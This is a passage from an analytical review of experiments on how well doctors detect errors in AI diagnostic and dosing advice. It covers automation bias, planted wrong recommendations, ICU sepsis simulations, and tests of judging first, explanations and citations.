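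*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, April 2026) reports a randomised trial of wrong AI diagnoses. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

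Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were correct. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with correct recommendations, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That figure does not measure how often physicians detected the errors, because consulting the AI was voluntary and some may have avoided an error by never seeing it. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM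 Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Every participant in this trial had 20 hours of AI training, so the trial can't show whether training affects automation bias, although Ashoo concludes that it made no difference. The trial does show that the training did not make physicians immune. There was also no group working without AI, so part of the gap could reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

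*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a control group, but its 111 participants were novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate than no explanation did. Correct explanations were not significantly better than none.

### Judgements made by eye

Clinicians can compare AI-generated text with a source, but when they judge an image by eye, they often have only the image and their own experience to help them check the AI's output.

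Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that supposedly came from an AI and suggested where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the experiment, reports that the surgeons rejected 28 of 71 wrong overlays (39.4%) and 23.1% of the correct ones. A surgeon who rejected overlays at random would reject both kinds at the same rate, so the gap of 16 percentage points measures how well these surgeons told good guidance from bad, and it is small. Still frames may make the task harder than it would be in an operation, where a surgeon can move the camera and pull on the tissue before cutting.

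Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a simulated AI suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

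The studies so far treat an AI error as something a clinician either accepts or rejects. But medical AI often outputs a number, and a clinician can move part of the way towards a wrong number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need that estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25%.

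Each expert assessed 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half of the images. The estimates came from a real model, with no planted errors. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and used it on others as well, and only about half of its results were highly accurate.

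The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also looked at which side of the 25% threshold, the one that matters for sequencing, each estimate fell on. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert had switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

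Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, where a harmful switch was impossible. The other 93% is therefore not the share of the AI's errors that the experts caught. On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Two estimates of the same image by eye will sometimes fall on different sides of a threshold, and no group assessed the images twice without AI to show how often this happens.

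In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 10% would end up near 20%, below the threshold, without having accepted the AI's answer. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. There were 19 harmful switches out of 280 in each condition. The final estimates after these switches were further from the truth under time pressure, but with so few cases and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

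Noradrenaline doses are also numbers, so a doctor can move partway towards a wrong recommendation. A doctor who would have left the pump at 0.15 might set it to 0.17 after the AI wrongly recommends 0.20. The hospital's log would record an override, although the AI's error had changed the dose.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

If an AI wrongly predicts that one group of patients responds better to a drug, a doctor can discover the error only by comparing how many patients recover, because no single case reveals it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether doctors make that comparison. They recruited people who said they were physicians through an online survey platform; 105 completed one experiment and 118 completed the other.

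The participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

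Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The physicians' treatment decisions helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, the average physician would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" ones, because fewer "low" patients received a drug that worked. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups and ignore total recoveries.

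In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0. The average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and would have seen around 13 of them recover without the drug.

It is unclear how far this reflects trust in AI. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same labels without any mention of AI, and members of the public behaved much the same way in an earlier version of their task that did not describe the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted whom they treated. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease except the label, so it was reasonable to follow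 it at first. Their final ratings are harder to defend because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. Comparing outcomes would be even harder in sepsis dosing, since real patients differ in many other ways and the results arrive late.

### Noticing that an AI has got worse

Hospitals also expect clinicians to notice when a system that used to work stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this by making an AI progressively worse while people used it (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

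The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with two visual displays of the sound, and classified each as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked. An AI also classified every recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers themselves so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the displays also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was broken.

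Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first had to listen, classify the recording and rate their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Psychologists call such a requirement cognitive forcing because it makes people work through the evidence themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants catch the AI's mistakes.

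Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The judge-first group's initial judgements, made without AI, stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than those unaided judgements. They caught some of the AI's errors but adopted others that they would not have made alone.

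Even in the first block, where the AI was right nine times out of ten, participants were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected about 10% of the AI's correct answers if none of them caught its one wrong answer, and about 21% if all of them did.

In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the accuracy of 58% is also the detection rate. Guessing would have given 50%. Anyone who realized that the AI was always wrong could have reversed its answers, but few participants were in a position to do so. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

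Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The two groups performed about equally overall. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is less convincing on its own. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance, so the results do not establish that judging first did harm.

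The participants' ratings offer a possible explanation. In the judge-first group, participants became less confident in their initial, unaided judgements before their trust in the AI fell, although those judgements were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

The heart-sound experiment complicates the case for showing a doctor the AI's noradrenaline dose only after she has chosen her own. Disagreement with the AI is useful if it prompts her to check the sensor. Participants in the experiment could replay the recording, but they couldn't examine the patient, look at the blood pressure or order an ultrasound scan, so they could only decide whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's. Judging first might work better when clinicians can check independent evidence,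 which this experiment didn't test.

The study's other limits mostly concern the malfunction. The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected results in the later blocks. The AI's total failure coincided with the mismatched displays, so either or both could explain the results in the last block. Real systems may fail more subtly, or only for some patients, which would be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that developers and hospitals, who can follow results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor who sees one case at a time.

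### Comparing the detection rates

The experiments with a usable rate line up as follows.

| Task | Who checked | Wrong outputs caught | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding invented statements in AI text (reported by Ashoo) | Junior clinicians | 16% | No better at higher stakes |
| Finding a dangerous prescription that the software missed (Lyell and colleagues) | Medical students | 22% | 51% with no software |
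| Rejecting a false drug warning (Lyell and colleagues) | Medical students | 36% | 93% kept the safe medicine with no software |
| Rating a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion (Dratsch, in *Augmentation or erosion?*) | Radiologists | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 80% to 82% otherwise |
| Rejecting wrong incision guidance (STITCHES) | Surgeons | 39% | 23% of correct guidance also rejected |
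| Rejecting a wrong heart-sound classification, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | Doctors and final-year students | 58% | 50% by guessing |

The two lowest detection rates for a whole group come from tasks where nothing pointed to the error and participants had to search for it among correct material. Rates were mostly higher when participants had to accept or reject a single output. This is the pattern we would expect if errors are harder to catch when verification is more complex. But the studies also differed in almost everything else, and the prescribing experiment, which deliberately varied complexity, found no effect.

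These figures can't be meaningfully averaged into one detection rate for clinicians, because the tasks, scoring and errors differed. Guessing would catch half of the errors when the choice is between normal and abnormal, but almost none when the task is to find an invented sentence in a page of text. The mammogram figure counts correct ratings, so a radiologist who rejected the AI's suggestion but chose another wrong rating counts as having missed the error. The researchers also chose how obvious to make the errors, and equally skilled participants would catch more blatant errors than subtle ones. Only some of the detection rates can be compared with a false override rate. The surgeons rejected 23% of correct guidance and the students overrode 8% of correct drug warnings, but Ashoo gives no such figure for the invented statements, and the last heart-sound block can't have one because every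 AI answer in it was wrong.

The frequency of errors also differs from real use. The AI was wrong in 30% to 100% of cases in the prescribing, mammogram and final heart-sound conditions. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so clinicians could catch a smaller share with a good system in daily use. However, a doctor on a ward knows her patient, can ask a colleague and faces the consequences of a mistake, all of which could help her catch more errors.

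All of these experiments tested only level 1 output, so they do not measure how raising the level of automation affects error detection. They show that clinicians already miss many errors at this level, where checking should be easiest because the output is in front of them and the patient has not yet been affected. Clinicians may well miss more at level 2, but to measure this, researchers would have to plant the same errors in a system that recommends a dose and in one that changes the dose unless someone stops it.

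## Simulated intensive care: how doctors handle unsafe treatment advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive care doctors advice on sepsis doses in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Some of the advice was so wrong that nearly any specialist would call it dangerous. The doctors caught a far larger share of the errors than participants did in most of the experiments from other specialties.

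### Six patients in a simulation suite

The suite held a mannequin that doctors could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. After examining a patient, the doctor chose a fluid rate and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the AI's doses along with four explanations, and the doctor answered the same questions again.

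Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They asked this separately because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous, and they explained the difference beforehand.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers told them that the system had done well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet evaluated it on current patients. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), lists the doses, with fluid in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

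| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 50, pneumonia, little fluid so far | Fluid 900, noradrenaline 0 | Fluid 40, noradrenaline 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | Fluid 70, noradrenaline 0.09 | Fluid 5, noradrenaline 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, Covid and a probable new infection | Fluid 50, noradrenaline 0.04 | Fluid 100, noradrenaline 0.54 |
| Man, 63, perforated bowel, already on noradrenaline 0.34 | Fluid 236, noradrenaline 0.38 | Fluid 20, noradrenaline 0 |
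| Woman, 33, infected and leaking heart valves | Fluid 30, noradrenaline 0.02 | Fluid 278, noradrenaline 0.47 |
| Man, 29, severe soft-tissue infection, already on noradrenaline 0.14 | Fluid 0, noradrenaline 0.19 | Fluid 377, noradrenaline 0.02 |

If doctors followed the AI's advice, the 84-year-old would get eight times the safe dose of noradrenaline, and the 63-year-old would be taken off the drug entirely while in shock. The AI's error for the woman with the misplaced sensor is only 0.05.

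### What the doctors stopped

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for a senior opinion on about 7 of the 13 unsafe recommendations they did not stop, and including these gives the paper's figure of 92% "stopped or escalated".

The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians "rejected" unsafe advice, compared with 29% for safe advice. This makes the doctors look better at spotting errors than they were, because the 92% includes requests for senior help, and a doctor may ask for help without noticing anything wrong. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any AI advice, so some of the 7 escalations would probably have happened anyway. The 29% counts only stops, and the equivalent figure for unsafe advice is 83%. Doctors also asked for help in 36% of cases after safe advice, so they stopped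 or escalated between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations.

Escalating to a senior colleague can still protect the patient. Festor and colleagues expect that the senior colleague would most likely reject the unsafe dose. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for doses this extreme.

Junior doctors, those with under five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. (These two figures can't average to the overall 83%, so one of the three must be slightly off.) Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, and they stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 91%. Juniors therefore depend more on having someone to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only where senior advice is available, which matters most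 at night.

The team also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. If the doctor had decided to stop the dose, the nurse suggested that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the doctor had, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and asked what would happen if the family learned that the doctor had gone against the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose.

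If a doctor had accepted the unsafe dose, the nurse followed a script and argued against it, asking, for example, whether the AI had ever seen a patient like this one. Only two doctors changed their decision, both for the worse, so the nurse didn't persuade anyone to stop a dose they had accepted. Probably only about six doctors had accepted it, which is too few to conclude that a sceptical nurse doesn't help.

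### If the system acts unless someone stops it

One in three recommendations in this experiment was unsafe, and no hospital would use a system that bad. Of the recommendations doctors stopped, nearly six in ten were for an unsafe dose. If only 5 in 100 recommendations were unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe recommendations and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Only about one in eight of the stopped recommendations would then be unsafe. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe, that share would fall to about one in 36.

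At level 1, an unnecessary rejection does little harm because the doctor gives the dose she would have chosen anyway, but at level 2 it interrupts a treatment. A system that reset the doses every hour for 12 patients would make 288 decisions a day. If 5% were unsafe, staff would stop about 91 a day, including 12 of the unsafe ones, and two or three unsafe doses would still go ahead. A hospital that bought the system to save work would want fewer interruptions. If staff responded by stopping only doses that looked clearly wrong, they would probably miss more of the unsafe ones.

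Some of the stops counted as unnecessary may have been reasonable. The doctors disagreed widely about the right doses before they saw any advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that the first choices of 19 of the same doctors were on average 217 ml of fluid per hour and 0.04 of noradrenaline away from the group's mean. A "safe" dose was one choice within that range, so a doctor at the other end of it could sincerely think it harmful. Doctors also had to give one answer for both drugs, so anyone who objected only to the fluid had to stop the noradrenaline as well.

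The 83% is probably too high for a real level 2 system. The researchers asked every doctor about every dose, which turned the task back into judging one recommendation at a time. In real use, the pump would run without prompting the doctor to review each dose. A distracted doctor would delay treatment at level 1, where the recommendation waits for her approval, but at level 2 the unsafe dose would go in. The doctors in the suite also had no competing work or time limit, and took about five and a half minutes per patient. They only had to say that they would stop the dose, before any of it had reached the patient.

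### Where the doctors looked

The eye-tracking analysis covered the 19 doctors whose tracking glasses worked, only six of whom were senior. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they evidently noticed that something was odd. But they looked at the monitor and the chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that doctors showed no outward sign of investigating why a recommendation might be unsafe.

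Rechecking the patient hardly matters for the errors in this experiment. The doctors had just examined the patient, and a doctor who has chosen a dose of 0.10 can reject 0.75 without looking at the monitor again. Rechecking matters more when the data are wrong, as with the misplaced sensor. In that case the AI's advice matches the doctor's own judgement, so she has even less reason to recheck than the doctors in the simulation had when they saw extreme doses.

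Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard against bad advice, on the theory that doctors who see the AI's reasons can spot flaws in them. The screen in the suite showed four explanations at once: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five measurements that had mattered most, and the three past patients who had influenced the AI most. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference reliably.

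A bigger problem with this test is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have used them to tell the two apart. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that doctors don't turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, and it can't show whether a good explanation would help.

The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A doctor's rating of each type of explanation was unrelated to how much she had looked at it. A hospital therefore can't learn from a staff survey whether doctors use the explanations, only whether they like having them.

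### How far advice moves a dose

Advice can also influence a doctor who doesn't follow it, as happened with the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured this influence with real recommendations from the AI Clinician. The researchers gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer. Some cases came without advice, some with the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, some with the AI's dose, and some with the AI's dose plus the five measurements that best explained it. The researchers compared the doses doctors chose for the same patient under these four conditions.

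| What doctors saw | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in noradrenaline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Adding an explanation to the recommended dose did not influence doctors more than the dose alone. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed it, and their experience made little or no difference. Nobody knows which of these recommendations were right, so the experiment doesn't measure how well doctors detect errors. But a shift of 0.05 is as large as the whole error in the case of the misplaced sensor.

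The doctors in the simulation suite, too, changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe advice was much further from the doctors' own doses, so even a small step towards it was large in absolute terms. As a share of that distance, the shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so the larger shift doesn't mean that doctors found unsafe advice more convincing.

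For some patients, including the 84-year-old, the unsafe advice noticeably shifted noradrenaline doses when all the doctors were included, but not when only those who hadn't asked for senior help were. So the doctors it influenced most were mostly those who wanted someone to check their decision. This supports counting escalations more strongly than the 92% figure does.

Clinicians also accept parts of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer hospital records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from those records. They deliberately chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, and found four patterns of behaviour:

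- Ignore: the AI affected none of the clinician's decisions.
- Rely: the clinician accepted at least part of the advice in every decision.
- Consider: the clinician either deferred to the advice or overrode it.
- Negotiate: the clinician followed some parts of the advice and adjusted, rejected or delayed others.

Most participants negotiated, meaning they followed some parts of the AI's advice but not others, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians in intensive care* (2023). This is easy when the AI only makes a suggestion, because a clinician can, for example, give the fluid now and see how the patient responds before raising the noradrenaline. If a device's only control is a stop button, clinicians who would have changed half of a recommendation have to accept or block all of it. A level 2 system would probably suit these clinicians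 better if they could adjust each drug separately.

Participants in that study rated the AI as more useful when its recommendations came with an explanation, but they did not agree with it more often. Everyone saw the recommendation without an explanation first, so the higher ratings could also come from growing familiarity with the system.

*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) looked at the design of the screen instead. In the study, 47 critical care doctors in Israel used a simulated system that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). One version displayed the ten measurements that most influenced the algorithm's predictions, and the others displayed the measurements doctors normally use. Doctors reported somewhat more trust in the system with the familiar measurements, a difference of borderline statistical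 significance, but the version did not affect how often they agreed with its predictions. Every prediction was accurate, so more trust was appropriate in this experiment. The study could not test whether the familiar display would also make doctors trust wrong predictions more, which would make errors harder to catch.

### Cues in place of a recommendation

An AI could also give doctors information to help them choose the dose themselves. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, call this information reasoning cues. They observed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four difficult sepsis cases, three with some form of AI and one without. The eight types of cue included unusual features of the case, the patient's risk under different treatments, how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment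 for similar patients, and a direct recommendation.

The cue about unusual features prompted doctors to recheck the patient's data, which the unsafe doses in the simulation suite had not done. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed no current valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue looked for further evidence about her heart and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. Such a cue might also help with the misplaced sensor. In that case, the woman's pressure reading would have dropped by 15 mmHg when someone lowered the bed, probably with no change in her heart rate. A note about that mismatch would direct doctors to the sensor, whereas the advice to "raise noradrenaline to 0.20" draws their attention away from it.

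However, merely mentioning a treatment still influenced doctors' decisions. In another case, every version of the AI mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw the AI's advice, 12 considered diuretics and 9 gave them, while only 1 of the 6 doctors without AI considered them. Such a mention can remind doctors of a good treatment they had overlooked, but it can also lead them to consider a bad one, and they may find this influence harder to notice than that of a recommendation.

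Doctors had little use for cues in routine decisions that guidelines already settle, and some wanted to form their own impression of the patient before seeing any cues. Sivaraman and colleagues did not plant errors or measure whether decisions improved, and only five or six doctors saw each combination of case and interface. Their results are a good reason to test cues against recommendations, but don't yet show that cues help doctors catch more errors.

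### Why the doctors caught more errors here

The intensive care doctors in the simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses, compared with 39% for the surgeons who judged incision guidance and 10% of general practitioners in a skin disease study that Nagendran and colleagues cite. Part of the difference could be that the intensive care doctors were more willing to reject advice of any kind, because they also stopped 29% of safe doses. But their rejection rates for unsafe and safe advice differed by 54 percentage points, compared with 16 for the surgeons, so they were also much better at distinguishing bad advice from good.

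The size of the errors is probably the main reason. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe could make the stopping rate too high. When they first tried the cases on other intensive care doctors, 93% of the ratings agreed with theirs about what was safe, so the difference between safe and unsafe doses was clear. The experiment gives a fair idea of how often doctors would stop a dose that is ten times too large, but almost no idea of how often they would stop one that is a third too large, which is presumably the more common error for a reasonably good system.

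Choosing a dose first may also have helped, although judging first did not help the participants who classified heart sounds. When those participants disagreed with the AI, they learned only that either they or the AI was wrong. Comparing doses also shows the size of the disagreement, so a doctor who has just chosen 0.10 can see that 0.75 is outside the range she would consider. This advantage would shrink as the AI's errors got smaller.

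The doctors also knew that nobody had evaluated the system on current patients, and being asked whether to stop each dose reminded them that it might be dangerous. A third of the advice was unsafe, so they had little time to become complacent. These conditions would all be different after six months of using a system that is nearly always right.

None of these studies compared levels of automation. Festor and colleagues came closest by asking about automatic administration, but they asked every doctor the same question, and the dose was hypothetical. Their 83% figure therefore doesn't measure how many unsafe doses doctors would catch if the pump had already started.

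## Trials of ways to help clinicians catch AI errors

The intensive care doctors in the simulation suite chose a dose before they saw the AI's dose, and then saw four explanations on the screen. Because every doctor did both, the experiment can't show whether choosing first or seeing the explanations helped. Other researchers have tested these kinds of measures more directly, mostly with written cases and always with AI that only gives advice.

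A good remedy helps clinicians catch more AI errors without making them reject much more correct advice. Few trials report enough to judge both. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that studies usually measured how well clinicians performed with AI, and much less often whether they followed its advice. Performance alone can be misleading, because average accuracy can rise when clinicians accept more correct advice, even if they catch fewer errors.

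### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Clinicians who form their own judgement first can compare the AI's answer with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own reasoning with the doctor's. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group worked alone with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers.

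Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who made their own judgment first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. The 3-point difference in final scores was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

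The trial by Everett and colleagues was a weak test of error detection. They planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so the trial mainly measured how much doctors gained from good advice. In the judge-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). In some of those 12 cases, the doctor presumably adopted an AI error.

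The heart-sound experiment did include wrong AI answers, and judging first didn't help there either. So neither trial supports judging first as a way to catch more errors. But neither put participants in the position of a doctor who has chosen a dose, then sees a wrong one from the AI and can check the sensor.

Judging first can also mislead clinicians if the AI sees their judgement. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the judge-first cases and 3% of the others, although the researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's input. The doctor may take this agreement for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her view.

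*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 61 published cases, with and without notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. Across 21 model configurations, the misleading notes made the AI leave out the correct diagnosis in an extra 5.4% of simulations on average. GPT-4o was the worst affected, at 29.8%, while the most resistant configurations of newer models hardly changed. In three of the models, telling the AI that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy. A simpler safeguard would be to have the AI finish its analysis from the case alone and hide it until the clinician has recorded her own. Software that calculates a noradrenaline dose from the monitor doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't receive the doctor's opinion.

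### Explanations and citations

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. The study tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They saw predictions from a standard AI and from a systematically biased one, and half of them also saw image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the AI.

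Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when it came with explanations. This difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better). The explanations may have had no effect or may have undone more than half of the harm, but they clearly didn't remove all of it. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them.

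Image explanations have not added much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas it had based its prediction on. The gain from adding the highlights was not statistically significant.

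Language models can explain their output in words, which clinicians can question more easily than a coloured patch on a scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. The control group had no AI. Each of the other groups saw a different form of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a description and one or two images. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and added none.

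The group with step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above the group with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (70%) as with a bare diagnosis (69% to 75%). With the reasoning, they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, and the AI was also right slightly more often. With the ranked list, they rejected only 20% to 37% of wrong first choices, and they rejected more of the correct ones than with the other formats. A list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. However, the AI was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always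 the same ones, so these rates could partly reflect which cases it got wrong.

Citations should help by giving the clinician evidence from outside the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

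Physicians who had been right when CORA was wrong kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases. Those who thought none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. The table shows these results next to Spitzer's. The ranges for the radiologists depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct.

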